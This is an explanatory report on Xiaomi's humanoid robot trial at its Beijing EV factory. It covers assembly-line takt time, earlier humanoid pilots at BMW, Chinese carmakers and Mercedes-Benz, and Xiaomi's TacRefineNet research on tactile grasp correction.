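# Xiaomi's trial of humanoid robots in its Beijing electric vehicle factory

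## Car assembly lines, their pace, and humanoid robots

In March 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of smartphones and household appliances that has sold electric cars since 2024, reported that two of its humanoid robots had worked for three hours at a station in its Beijing car factory. The robots loaded self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread as a machine drives them in. By the company's count, they succeeded in 90.2% of attempts while meeting the line's pace of one car every 76 seconds. The report drew attention because it gave figures on whether humanoids can match the pace of a car line, the central question of TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task* reports that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC that keeping up with that pace was the biggest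 challenge.

### The Beijing factory

Xiaomi builds its cars in Yizhuang, an industrial district in south-eastern Beijing. In November 2021 the company signed an agreement with the local development zone to build a factory there in two phases, each with a capacity of 150,000 cars a year, and to reach mass production by 2024, EqualOcean reported. Xiaomi met that deadline. Its first car, the SU7 sedan, went on sale on 28 March 2024, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *New Achievement of Beijing's Intelligent Manufacturing Sector* (2024), and the first buyers received theirs on 3 April.

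The factory also makes the YU7, a sport utility vehicle (SUV), according to Weber's *Humanoid Robots Assemble Electric Vehicles in China* (2026). In the summer of 2026 Xiaomi unveiled a third family, the SkyNomad, a large SUV with a petrol engine that extends its battery range. A June notice from China's industry ministry gives the Beijing factory's address as the production site for cars of this type, according to the technology site IT之家's *小米汽车科技有限公司增加增程式电动乘用车产品品种* (2026).

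The site covers 718,000 square metres and includes a 2.5-kilometre test track. Its six workshops handle die casting, stamping, bodies, paint, final assembly and batteries (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Stamping presses cut and bend sheet metal into panels. The body shop joins panels and castings into a bare shell, the paint shop coats the shell, and final assembly adds parts such as wiring, glass, seats, the dashboard and wheels.

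In die casting, a machine forces molten metal into a steel mould under high pressure. Xiaomi uses a very large-scale version called gigacasting. A single aluminium casting above the rear wheels replaces 72 parts that a conventional plant would weld together at 840 points, according to KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots*. Castings can have internal flaws. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, has said that an X-ray machine paired with an AI vision model checks a large casting for them in two seconds, ten times as fast as a manual inspection, TechNode reported. The humanoids' nut-loading station is in the same die-casting workshop, according to Supercar Blondie.

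The body shop has the most machinery. More than 700 industrial robots work on its lines, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *Foreign Diplomats Experience “Fast & Furious” at Xiaomi EV Hyperfactory* (2024). But Lei gave a figure of 600 to 700 for the whole factory in a February 2026 broadcast, and KrASIA gives 1,000. The sources were probably counting different kinds of machine.

Output has grown far beyond the 150,000 cars a year that the first phase was designed to make. Xiaomi delivered 411,082 cars in 2025, according to its annual report. Its *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 104,199 deliveries for the second quarter of 2026, and 凤凰网's *小米三季度营收1072亿元，汽车业务收入超239亿元、交付超10万辆* (2026) gives 100,975 for the third. Xiaomi delivered more than 50,000 cars in each of October and November, according to Sia's *Xiaomi Auto's Monthly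 Deliveries Exceed 50,000 Units for Second Consecutive Month* (2026). It still looks certain to miss its target for the year. By the end of October it had delivered about 336,000 of a planned 550,000 cars, according to AsiaOne's *Xiaomi's October EV deliveries top 50k, hit 2026 monthly high* (2026). After November's deliveries, it would need roughly 160,000 more in December.

### Takt time and cycle time

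Takt time (from the German word for a musical beat) is the interval at which a line must finish each car, and so the time each station has for its work. Planners calculate it by dividing the available working time by the number of cars they want. For example, a plant that wants 758 cars from two eight-hour shifts (57,600 seconds) must finish one every 76 seconds. Xiaomi's takt time is also 76 seconds, or about 47 cars an hour.

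Building a car takes much longer than 76 seconds. An assembly line divides the work among many stations, which all work at once on different cars. If a line had 100 stations and each car spent 76 seconds at each one, a car would take 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours, to pass through, but a finished car would still leave the line every 76 seconds.

Cycle time is the time a worker or machine takes to do its task once. An engineer can measure it with a stopwatch at the station, whereas the production plan sets the takt time. At every station, the cycle time must be no longer than the takt time. If the takt time is 76 seconds, a worker who needs 60 seconds has 16 to spare. One who needs 80 seconds falls four seconds further behind with each car and is a whole car behind after 19. If nobody steps in, the entire line slows to that station's pace and produces 45 cars an hour.

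Plants have several ways to deal with a slow station. They can move some of its work to a neighbouring station with time to spare. They can set up two identical stations that take alternate cars, which gives each station 152 seconds per car. They can also keep a buffer, a small stock of finished parts between sections, so that a short delay upstream does not hold up the people downstream.

Without a buffer, a station has to finish its work within the takt time on every car, not just on average. Suppose a station takes 67 seconds on nine cars and 97 seconds on the tenth. Its average is 70 seconds, which is within the takt time, but it overruns on one car in ten, or nearly five times an hour at this pace. Each time, someone has to decide whether to have a colleague help, let the car move on with the job unfinished, or stop the line. If the car moves on, a repair worker has to find and complete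 the job later, often with other parts now in the way. Stopping the line makes everyone on it wait, and a ten-minute stop means about eight fewer cars built.

The 76 seconds are therefore the pace of a line while it is running, and are a poor guide to how many cars the factory builds in a month. Domus' *Xiaomi’s impressive new EV up close in 10 photos* (2024) gives the factory's full capacity as both one car every 76 seconds and 40 cars an hour, which is one every 90 seconds. Both figures could be right if the line stands still for about nine minutes in each hour, but that is a guess. Early output was further below the 76-second pace. The factory took 230 days to build its first 100,000 cars, or about 435 a day, and a line running at that pace would build 435 cars in a little over nine hours.

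By 2025 Xiaomi was delivering more cars than a single line could plausibly make at one every 76 seconds. It delivered 411,082 that year, and such a line would make about 415,000 only if it ran day and night all year without a pause. No car line runs like that, so the company must have been using more than one line or a faster pace. The monthly figures for late 2026 make this clearer, since one such line could make only about 34,000 cars in a 30-day month. It is unclear whether the factory's second phase accounts for the difference. In September 2026 the project was still collecting construction approvals, and IT之家's *小米汽车二期工厂关键进展，建设工程档案验收意见审批通过* (2026) described the doubling of capacity as still to come.

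### What conventional robots do, and what people still do

The usual industrial robot is a single arm with about six joints, bolted to the floor and fitted with one tool, such as a welding gun or a gripper. Engineers program it with a series of positions, which it repeats in the same order for years, with an error of a fraction of a millimetre. It can hold a heavy tool at an awkward angle all night. It is well suited to spot welding, painting, lifting panels and laying down beads of glue.

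This depends on how engineers arrange the space around the arm. A fixture (a frame with clamps and pins) holds each part in exactly the same place, because an arm that only replays stored positions will go through its welding motions even if the part is missing. A fence keeps people out, since a fast, heavy arm can kill someone and in its basic form cannot detect people. When the product changes, engineers have to write new programs and often build new fixtures and grippers. A plant that makes hundreds of thousands of similar bodies can easily spread that cost across them.

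Visitors from the trade magazine DirectIndustry (2024) toured the Beijing factory in July 2024 and saw rows of robot arms placing parts and welding. Self-driving carts carried pallets across the floor and stopped when the visitors' vehicle crossed their path. The visitors saw few people. Xiaomi told them that 100% of the key processes in the body shop were automated. That figure covers only key processes, and the visitors also saw workers overseeing the larger machines and pushing side doors off a conveyor.

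In most car plants, the people are concentrated in final assembly, where much of their work involves parts that bend or change shape when gripped, which engineers call flexible workpieces. A wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through the whole car, lies differently every time a worker picks it up. Carpets, hoses and rubber door seals behave in much the same way. Fitting these parts takes more than following a stored list of positions, because the worker has to look, pull, feel where the part has caught and try again. Much of the work is also done inside the car body, where a large robot arm barely fits. Each car may also need a different seat, trim or connector from the one in front of it.

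Other manual jobs look simple, such as sorting jumbled parts from a box into the order in which the line will need them, carrying the box away, or putting a small part into a machine that does the rest. A conventional robot could do many of these jobs if engineers built a feeder, a fixture and a fence for each one, but often the job is too small, or changes too often, to justify the expense. The first two tasks that Lei named for the humanoids, loading nuts and moving boxes of material, are of this kind.

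### Humanoid robots and how to measure them

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and two hands, and moves on legs or sometimes wheels. Weber describes a narrower group, two-legged machines that copy the human body in shape, function and movement, but companies also use the word for wheeled robots. A conventional robot arm replays a program, whereas a neural network chooses the movements of Xiaomi's humanoids from camera images as they work. This lets them handle a part that lies slightly askew, but they can fail on any attempt, even one that looks just like those before it. Their reliability is therefore measured as a success rate over many attempts.

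The simplest statistic is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot did the task correctly. It depends on what counts as an attempt. If a job consists of placing two parts, and each placement independently succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in only 81% of jobs (0.9 × 0.9). The robot's success rate is therefore 90% if engineers count parts and 81% if they count whole jobs. Xiaomi counts whole jobs, since its results announcement gives the 90.2% rate for "dual-side tasks", in which the nuts on both sides of the workpiece have to go in. The rate also depends on whether attempts have a time limit. Without one, a nut seated correctly after two minutes counts as a success, but on a 76-second line it is more useful to count it as a failure.

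An intervention is any moment when a person corrects, restarts or takes over from the robot. A success rate can leave these out. If a robot drops a part, waits for a technician to hand it back and then completes the job, a lenient evaluator would count a success, although the factory has paid for a robot and a technician to do one person's work. The number of interventions per hour, or per hundred attempts, shows how closely somebody has to watch the robot.

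Mean time between failures is the total hours worked divided by the number of failures. If every bad attempt counts as a failure, the figure can be calculated from the success rate and the pace. With one attempt every 76 seconds, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once every two hours, or nearly four times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 21 hours. Companies may instead count only the failures that stop the robot, so a robot that sometimes misplaces a part but keeps working can have a modest success rate and still have a very long time between failures.

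Lei said in March 2026 that mean time between failures and the success rate on single tasks were steadily improving, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). The success rate is much quicker to measure, since a robot at this pace makes 47 attempts an hour. Measuring the time between failures requires a test long enough to include several failures, because a robot that gets through one shift without a failure might average either ten or a thousand hours between them.

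## The first humanoid pilots in car plants, 2024 and 2025

BMW, Mercedes-Benz and several Chinese carmakers began factory trials of humanoid robots in 2024, before Xiaomi did, while Tesla and Hyundai worked on robots of their own. The best documented trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a humanoid loaded sheet metal in 2025. That trial led to a public argument about how much work the robot had actually done.

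### Figure 02 at BMW's Spartanburg plant

BMW's partner was Figure AI, or Figure, a Californian company that Brett Adcock founded in 2022. They announced a commercial agreement in January 2024. Del Rey (2025) noted in the Fortune article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* that neither company had disclosed the deal's price or length.

Later in 2024 the company's second robot, Figure 02, spent several weeks at the plant putting sheet-metal parts into fixtures. BMW Group called the test successful, but said that no Figure robots remained at the plant and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any back. According to BMW Group, Figure 02 is about 170 centimetres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms. Each hand has 16 degrees of freedom, meaning its joints can move in 16 independent ways.

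Robots did return, for a much longer deployment in the body shop. Their task was to load a welding cell, an enclosed space in which conventional robot arms weld together the parts on a fixture. Someone has to put the parts on the fixture first, and at Spartanburg that is normally a worker's job. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's closing report of November 2025, and the description that BMW's spokesman gave to Fortune agree on the main steps:

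1. The robot picks sheet-metal parts from a rack or bin, using both hands.
2. It walks with them to the welding cell, where a door opens to give access to the fixture.
3. It sets the parts down on the fixture, to within 5 millimetres. It has about two seconds to place a part.
4. When all three parts are in position, the robot arms weld them and feed the result into the main line.

The whole cycle was supposed to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading once the door had opened. Xiaomi's takt time is similar, at 76 seconds, and in both jobs the humanoid feeds a machine that does the joining. But Figure 02 handled sheet-metal parts, which are much larger than the nuts Xiaomi's robot handles, and it also had to walk between the rack and the cell.

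### The dispute over how much the robots did

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Del Rey asked BMW for details, spokesman Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time. It was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. Wilson would not say whether the plant had a single robot or several that took turns.

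Adcock told a conference in early March that the robots were running every day in BMW's largest plant. According to BMW, the work moved into production hours sometime that month, still with one robot doing the same task. At the end of March, Adcock posted a video of a robot loading parts on the live line, with a second robot standing idle beside it. Del Rey could not establish whether the second robot was there to take over when the first ran out of charge or only for the camera.

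Fortune published the article on 6 April. BMW declined to comment on the difference between the two accounts, and Figure did not answer the magazine's questions. According to The Mimic, a robotics website, Adcock said after publication that the article contained "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and that Figure's lawyers would pursue every available remedy, including defamation claims. The site reports that no lawsuit has become public.

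Reuters had reported in February that Figure was trying to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion, so an exaggerated account of its work with its main customer would have mattered to investors.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Roboticists often use "end-to-end" for a system in which one neural network handles everything from camera image to movement, and Adcock could also have meant that the robot did its one job from start to finish. "Fleet" is harder to defend as a description of one robot at a time, practising when the line was not running. BMW's account of the situation in February is more credible, because BMW had no obvious reason to play down a project it was publicising, and Adcock's reply, as The Mimic quotes it, contains no number of robots or hours that would contradict Wilson.

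### What the closing report contains

Figure and BMW both confirm the later work on the live line. Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours and had contributed to the production of more than 30,000 X3 SUVs. BMW Group gave the same totals in early 2026. The robots' contribution was to load parts for those cars, at an average of three parts per car, or one cycle of the task. Figure also estimated that its robots had taken 1.2 million steps and covered 200 miles, which is about 40 steps and 11 metres per car.

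The length of the deployment is less clear. Figure puts it at 11 months and BMW at ten, and both say the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Ten months of such shifts would come to more than 2,000 hours, but the robots ran for about 1,250, enough for 125 shifts or about six months of working days. Figure's own text also mentions six months of daily runtime. The longer periods most likely include the months of practice and setup, when the robot was not yet working full shifts. This would also fit BMW's statement that production work began only in March.

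Figure named three measures by which it judged the robot:

- Cycle time, with a requirement of 84 seconds in total and 37 for loading.
- Placement accuracy, the percentage of cycles in which the robot loaded all three parts correctly. The target was above 99% in each shift.
- Interventions, for which Figure counted pauses and resets. The goal was none in a shift.

These targets are demanding. At 84 seconds a cycle, a robot could complete about 428 cycles in a ten-hour shift, and if it just met the 99% accuracy target, it would get about four of them wrong. Figure, like Xiaomi, counts whole jobs, so the robot must load all three parts correctly for a cycle to count as a success. If errors on the three parts were independent, it could misplace only about one part in 300.

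Figure published the required cycle time and its targets for accuracy and interventions, but not what the robot achieved on any of them. The report mentions "every intervention logged", so Figure presumably has a count, and it is presumably not zero. The 99% is a target, so it isn't comparable with Xiaomi's measured success rate of 90.2%.

If the robots completed 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours, they averaged one every 150 seconds, against a requirement of 84. At the required pace they would have completed more than 53,000. The robot could still have met the 84 seconds whenever it had work to do, because the hours may include time when the line was stopped, or when the robot was waiting for parts or still practising. Figure may also have counted the hours of both robots if two were ever switched on together. Still, the published totals are no evidence that the robot met the requirement, and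 they are consistent with a good deal of slow running or idle time.

Figure was more open about what broke, and reported that the forearm was the part that failed most often. The forearm has to fit three degrees of freedom, electronics and cables into a narrow space, and it gets hot. In Figure 02, a small circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Figure describes hardware failures as minimal over the 1,250 hours but gives no number, so outsiders cannot calculate a mean time between failures.

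BMW's account is mostly about how to introduce a robot into a plant. The company chose the body shop because the people there were already used to automation. It found that it had to involve the IT, workplace safety, production process and logistics departments from the start. It also reported that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to regular shifts faster than expected. BMW wrote that the trial had shown "measurable added value" but did not publish the measurement.

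Both companies judged the trial good enough to continue. In 2026 BMW started a pilot in Leipzig with another maker's robot and brought Figure 03 to Spartanburg for a different job. In the BMW press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes the new task as taking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Ulrich Wieland, the plant's vice-president for logistics, told the New York Times in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans" and that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

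### UBTECH's Walker S robots in Chinese plants

UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, placed its robots with many more carmakers than Figure did. From early 2024 it worked with Nio, Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor, FAW-Volkswagen and Geely, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH's new humanoid robot on duty at Zeekr factory* (2024). It also partners with BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars.

In the summer of 2024, a robot called the Walker S Lite spent 21 consecutive days in the Ningbo factory of Zeekr, a luxury electric brand owned by Geely. It packed and secured cargo and moved heavy loads onto a self-driving cart. The robot navigated with a map it built from camera images. To teach it its movements, engineers had trained a neural network to copy recorded demonstrations. The trial was also partly a training exercise. Under the partnership, Geely supplied the tasks, and Miracle Automation, a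 maker of factory equipment, helped collect data and adapt the workplace to the robot. Shenzhen Daily's account is based on information from UBTECH and doesn't include how many loads the robot moved or how often it needed help.

UBTECH (2025) announced in November that it had started delivering a first batch of several hundred Walker S2 robots, a newer model. Orders exceeded 800 million yuan, more than the company's revenue of 621 million yuan in the first half of 2025. The head of an American robotics company dismissed a video of the delivery as fake. UBTECH replied that such doubts came from a lack of understanding of Chinese manufacturing and supply chains, as Global Times' *Doubts on China's robotics strength* (2025) reported. The company later said it had met its target of delivering 500 factory humanoids in 2025.

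Orders are poor evidence of how well a robot works. In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that manufacturers were ordering humanoids for fear of falling behind competitors. He also said that the Walker S2 was only 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTECH hoped to reach 80% by 2027. The Irish Times published the interview as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

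If a worker does a job in 60 seconds, a robot that is half as productive needs 120 seconds, and one that is 30% as productive needs 200. Neither could keep up with a line that has a fixed pace of 76 seconds. A robot that is 80% as productive would need 75 seconds and could just keep up.

Away from the line, a robot can make up for being slow by working longer hours. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, argued that 80% might be good enough because robots do not take breaks or holidays. At that level, a robot would need ten hours to do the work a person does in eight. At 50% it would need 16 hours, which a factory that runs day and night could accept. At 30% it would need almost 27 hours, so even a robot that never stopped could not replace one worker on one shift. These figures assume that the robot works unattended, but the Walker S2 still needed a person to change its hands when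 it switched tasks.

UBTECH had another reason to put robots into factories before they were good at the work. Tam expected later models to learn from the data that current ones collected there, so a delivered robot may be there mainly to gather data. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis, a market research company, told the Financial Times that most humanoids deployed in China were in research centres with government backing, and that many of the publicised factory cases were demonstrations or proofs of concept. *UBTech*, a 2026 comment by MERICS, a German think tank on China, similarly says that the company's partnerships with technology giants had not gone beyond pilots and concept tests. The number of Walkers working on car lines at the end of 2025 was therefore probably below 500.

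### Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik's Apollo

Mercedes-Benz announced its trial in March 2024, using a robot called Apollo from the Texas company Apptronik. Apollo stands 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 metres) tall and can lift 55 pounds (25 kilograms), according to Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024). Mercedes planned for Apollo to bring parts to workers on the line and inspect components.

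A year later, fewer than ten of the robots were in use, in Berlin and in Kecskemét, Hungary, according to All About Industries' *Mercedes invests in humanoid robots*. They were still learning, and Mercedes-Benz employees were teaching them by teleoperation, in which a person performs a task by controlling the robot from a distance and the robot learns from the recorded movements. Mercedes-Benz's *AI and humanoid robots* (2025) describes this as a way to pass on the practical knowledge of production staff, who also used augmented reality, which overlays computer images on the user's view of the real world.

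Mercedes-Benz planned to move to autonomous work next, at its Berlin site. This is easy to miss in coverage of the time, because a photograph of a humanoid carrying a box doesn't show whether someone is steering it. Mercedes-Benz wrote that the Apollos had been collecting data in a production environment, while All About Industries called it a test production environment. They were not yet doing a regular job on a car line. CarSifu's *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* reported that the carmaker had nevertheless invested a low double-digit million euro sum in Apptronik, and that Mercedes-Benz's production chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists the company planned to use the robots at other sites.

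The project has since moved on to autonomous sorting. In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced tests of the newer Apollo 2 in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot sorts loose metal brackets from a pile into the right containers. One AI model plans the steps, and a second, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controls the arms and five-fingered hands. This second model is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

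That rate comes from the laboratory that makes the software, and Gasgoo's report omits the number of attempts, the robot's speed and what counted as an attempt. If an attempt was a single bracket and a container needed ten, the robot would fill only about two in three containers without a mistake. The result is much better if an attempt was a full container. More than two and a half years after the first announcement, the project was still a proof of concept.

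### The state of the evidence before Xiaomi's trial

Almost all the work in these pilots was moving, loading or sorting parts. UBTECH and Mercedes-Benz also listed quality checks among their robots' tasks but published no results for them. Figure 02 had the hardest job that the companies described in any detail, because it combined walking, a tolerance in millimetres and a time limit. Even in that job, the humanoid took over the work a person does between two machines, and conventional robots did the welding.

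The accounts that Figure, UBTECH and Mercedes-Benz published in 2024 and 2025 include targets, totals and orders, but not the success rates the robots achieved. For example, by the end of 2025 the public could learn that a humanoid had loaded 90,000 parts at a BMW plant, but not how many it had dropped. UBTECH's productivity figure was published in January 2026, and the 96% figure for Apollo 2 followed in November.

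All of these performance figures also come from companies with an interest in the outcome. BMW is the closest to an independent source, since it is a customer that publicly contradicted Figure and later confirmed Figure's totals. But BMW was also promoting the project, and it has not said whether it counted the parts itself or took the numbers from Figure. Fortune compared Adcock's description of the work with BMW's but did not measure the robots' performance on site.

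The Spartanburg trial showed that a humanoid could do one loading job on a live car production line, day after day, for about six months. This was an advance on a laboratory demonstration. The trial did not establish how often the robot failed, how often people had to help it, or whether it kept to the required 84 seconds.

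## Xiaomi's first humanoid and its work on touch, 2022 to 2025

Xiaomi showed its first humanoid robot, CyberOne, in August 2022, 17 months before BMW and Figure announced their agreement. CyberOne was built for stage demonstrations and was far too weak for the jobs that carmakers later gave to humanoids. Over the next three years, Xiaomi moved its robotics team into the car factory. The team also began working on how a robot hand can grip a small part in exactly the right position, which matters more than walking at a nut-loading station.

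### CyberOne

Lei Jun presented CyberOne at a product launch in Beijing on 11 August 2022. The robot walked to the middle of the stage, gave Lei a flower, posed for a selfie and walked off, according to Engadget's *Xiaomi beats Tesla to building a working robot* (2022). It was 177 centimetres tall and weighed 52 kilograms, according to Zawya's *Xiaomi unveils CyberOne*, which reproduces the company's press release.

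CyberOne had 21 degrees of freedom across 13 joints. Its legs and arms used some of these, so it can't have had many left for its fingers, whereas Figure 02 has 16 in each hand. CyberOne's hip motors could briefly produce 300 newton-metres of torque, ten times the rated torque of its arm motors. Each hand could hold 1.5 kilograms, while Figure 02 can carry 20 kilograms and Apollo can lift 25.

Much of the press release is about perception. CyberOne had a depth camera to measure distance, and software to recognise people, gestures and facial expressions. Xiaomi also said the robot could distinguish 85 kinds of environmental sound and 45 categories of human emotion, and could comfort a sad user. Experts regard this kind of emotion recognition as essentially unscientific, according to The Verge Today's *Xiaomi cyberone humanoid robot tesla optimus bot specs comparison*. The same article describes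 a video in which CyberOne falls over repeatedly, and adds that the robot could not get up by itself. It called CyberOne a slick package with no surprising abilities, and said the two-legged machines made by the American company Boston Dynamics moved better.

Lei said that each CyberOne would cost 600,000 to 700,000 yuan (about $89,100 to $104,000 at the time), which ruled out mass production. The press release mentions industrial robots only as one field that might eventually benefit from the technology, along with companion and public service robots. One feature relevant to factory work was that people could program CyberOne by showing it a movement instead of writing code.

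### From the phone department to the car factory

Xiaomi set up its robotics division in 2021 as part of its mobile phone department. The division's first product was a robot dog, CyberDog. Neither CyberDog nor CyberOne had substantial revenue or profit targets, and insiders thought both were more useful as marketing than as products, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi Appoints Two Executives to Robotics Division* (2023). In March 2023 Xu Duo took over the division from Zhang Lei, who had been running it alongside Xiaomi's wearables business. Xu's deputy, Xiang Diyun, also co-wrote the company's later paper on touch.

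In April 2023 Xiaomi registered a separate robot company in Yizhuang, the district where it was building the car factory. The robot company moved into the factory on 4 June 2024, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi Robot Company Officially Moves into the Xiaomi Auto Beijing Factory*. Zeng Xuezhong, the head of the phone department, said at the time that Xiaomi had hundreds of people working on robot research and development, and that it was introducing humanoids into its own manufacturing in phases, starting with specialised robots for certain tasks.

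ChinaTalk's *Xiaomi's Hard Tech Balancing Act* (2025) reported that the robotics laboratory had become part of the car business, and counted this among the setbacks in Xiaomi's push into advanced technology. The move may have been a setback for anyone hoping to sell robots to households, but it made sense for factory work because the engineers now had real car parts and a working production line close by.

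In November 2025 Lei told Beijing Daily that humanoid robots would work in Xiaomi's factories on a large scale within five years (Gizmochina, *Humanoid robots will enter Xiaomi factories at scale within five years*, 2025). He also expected Xiaomi to bring them into homes later, a market he thought could be worth a trillion yuan, according to TechNode.

This forecast is hard to check because, in a factory with at least 600 conventional robots, "large-scale" could reasonably mean a hundred humanoids or several thousand. The deadline has also shifted from November 2030, five years after the interview, into 2031, because TechNode again gave the period as the next five years when Lei repeated the forecast in March 2026. Lei was also promoting a business he runs, so the forecast is better evidence of what Xiaomi intends than of what its robots will be able to do.

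### Why cameras fail at the moment of contact

To pick up a part, a robot usually estimates the part's position from camera images, plans a grasp and then closes its hand. Each stage can add a small error, so the fingers may end up a few millimetres from where they should be. This hardly matters when the robot is moving a box, but when it has to fit the part onto something, an error in the grip carries over into the placement.

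Once the hand has closed, a second look with the camera is of little use. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *TacRefineNet* that the fingers often cover the point of contact, that a thin edge offers few visual cues even when it is in view, and that depth cameras give noisy or blurred readings near thin or reflective objects. The problem is worst for plates, discs and rods, which the hand has to hold by a narrow edge. Many metal car parts are thin and shiny, and the hand largely hides small ones when it picks them up.

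A touch sensor in the fingertip measures contact directly, and neither poor lighting nor an obstructed view affects it. TacRefineNet, the method Wang and colleagues developed at Xiaomi, uses only such sensors for the last correction of a grasp. They published the first version of their paper on it in September 2025. Xiaomi presented the method publicly on 5 February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Xiaomi's robot breaks through the tactile sensing bottleneck*. The researchers have since revised the paper heavily, with a different training method and new results.

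### How TacRefineNet corrects a grasp

Before the robot can correct a grasp, it needs an example of a good one. In the revised version, a person places the hand in the desired position on the part, and the system records the fingertip readings and the angles of the finger joints. This recording is the target. The robot then works in a loop:

1. The hand closes on the part in a rough grasp, which the robot has planned by other means, such as cameras.
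2. A sensor in each fingertip measures the pressure at 99 points, arranged in a grid of 11 by 9 and about 1.1 millimetres apart. The result is a small image in which each pixel is a pressure.
3. A neural network compares these images and the current joint angles with the target.
4. From the difference, the network predicts how far the wrist should move and turn.
5. The hand opens, the wrist makes the correction, and the hand closes again.

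The robot repeats steps 2 to 5 until the readings match the target or it reaches a set number of corrections. In the paper, the predicted correction to the wrist is Δx = π(I_current, I_target, q_current, q_target), where I stands for the pressure images from all the fingers, q for the joint angles and π for the network.

The network processes the current and target images with two identical branches, a design called Siamese, so any difference between the branches' results comes from a difference between the grasps. The network predicts the correction directly from that difference, without first calculating where the part is.

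Xiaomi's five-fingered hand can't easily shift a badly gripped object with small finger movements, as a person can with a coin. It has 11 degrees of freedom, but motors drive only six of the joints, and the others move with them. TacRefineNet therefore uses the wrist for fine movement and the fingers only to grip, feel and let go.

The hand releases the part at every correction (step 5), so something else has to keep it from falling, such as a tray, a fixture or the robot's other hand.

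Each correction also takes time. Processing the sensor readings and running the network takes only about a tenth of a second, but the hand then has to open, move and close. If that took two seconds, five corrections would take ten of the 76 seconds that Xiaomi's line allows.

Touch also can't detect every kind of error. If a long, smooth rod slides lengthwise or spins on its axis in the hand, the fingertips feel the same pressure as before. An object can be out of place in six ways, three of position and three of angle, and the network corrects only those that change the pressure pattern. It corrects two for rods and three each for plates and discs. Wang and colleagues left out the rest because training the network to predict them would only have added noise.

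### Training without a real hand

A neural network of this kind needs many examples of grasps and the corrections they require. Collecting them on a real robot would be slow, so Wang and colleagues generated them in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how objects move and touch. They modelled each fingertip as a grid of small balls on elastic joints, which give way on contact and push back harder as the force increases, much as the real sensor's rubber skin does.

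In the simulator, a virtual hand grasped 15 objects (five plates, five discs and five rods) from many slightly different positions. The researchers discarded any grasp in which the open hand overlapped the object or the fingertips did not make proper contact. For each remaining grasp, they recorded the wrist position, joint angles and pressure images, producing 156,007 samples, or about 10,400 per object.

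Computing a correction requires two samples, both grasps of the same object. The researchers treat one as the current grasp and the other as the target, and the correction is the difference between the two wrist positions. The simulator provides both positions exactly, so nobody has to label the data. During training, the computer drew pairs at random and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error of its predicted corrections.

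Pairing the samples greatly increases the amount of training data. The researchers trained on 90% of the samples, about 9,400 for an average object, and these can form nearly 88 million pairs. Pairing also allows any sample to serve as the target. An engineer who wants the robot to hold a part differently can therefore record a new target without retraining the network, as long as the new grasp is within the range of positions covered in the simulation.

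Simulated pressure never matches real pressure exactly. To prepare the network for this, the researchers randomly scaled the pressure images up or down by as much as 20% and added small errors to the joint angles. They then used the network on the real hand without further training.

Xiaomi Tech's *TacRefineNet*, a summary of the company's own post about the method, describes the method as needing no 3D model of the object. This is true when the robot is working, but the simulator needs the shape of every object used in training, so somebody has to supply a model at that stage.

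### Results on the real hand

In the revised paper, each attempt starts with the hand in a random position near the target and allows up to five corrections. An attempt succeeds if the hand ends up within 10 millimetres and 10 degrees of the target. Wang and colleagues made ten attempts with each of the 15 objects on the real robot, 150 in total.

The robot succeeded in 121 of 150 attempts (80.7%) when the target was fixed as the grasp a person had demonstrated, and in 89 of 150 (59.3%) when targets were drawn at random from the range of the training data. After five corrections, the average errors were about 5.2 millimetres and 3.5 degrees.

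The September 2025 version reported much smaller errors, but for a narrower task. The policy, the trained network that controls the robot, worked on only one object. Wang and colleagues compared a policy trained purely in simulation with one also trained on a small set of real touch readings. In three groups of tests, the simulation-only policy succeeded in 80%, 40% and 100% of attempts. The policy trained with real data succeeded every time, with average position errors of 1.1 to 2.7 millimetres. In a further test with 16 combinations of starting and target position, the best result was an error of 2 millimetres after ten corrections.

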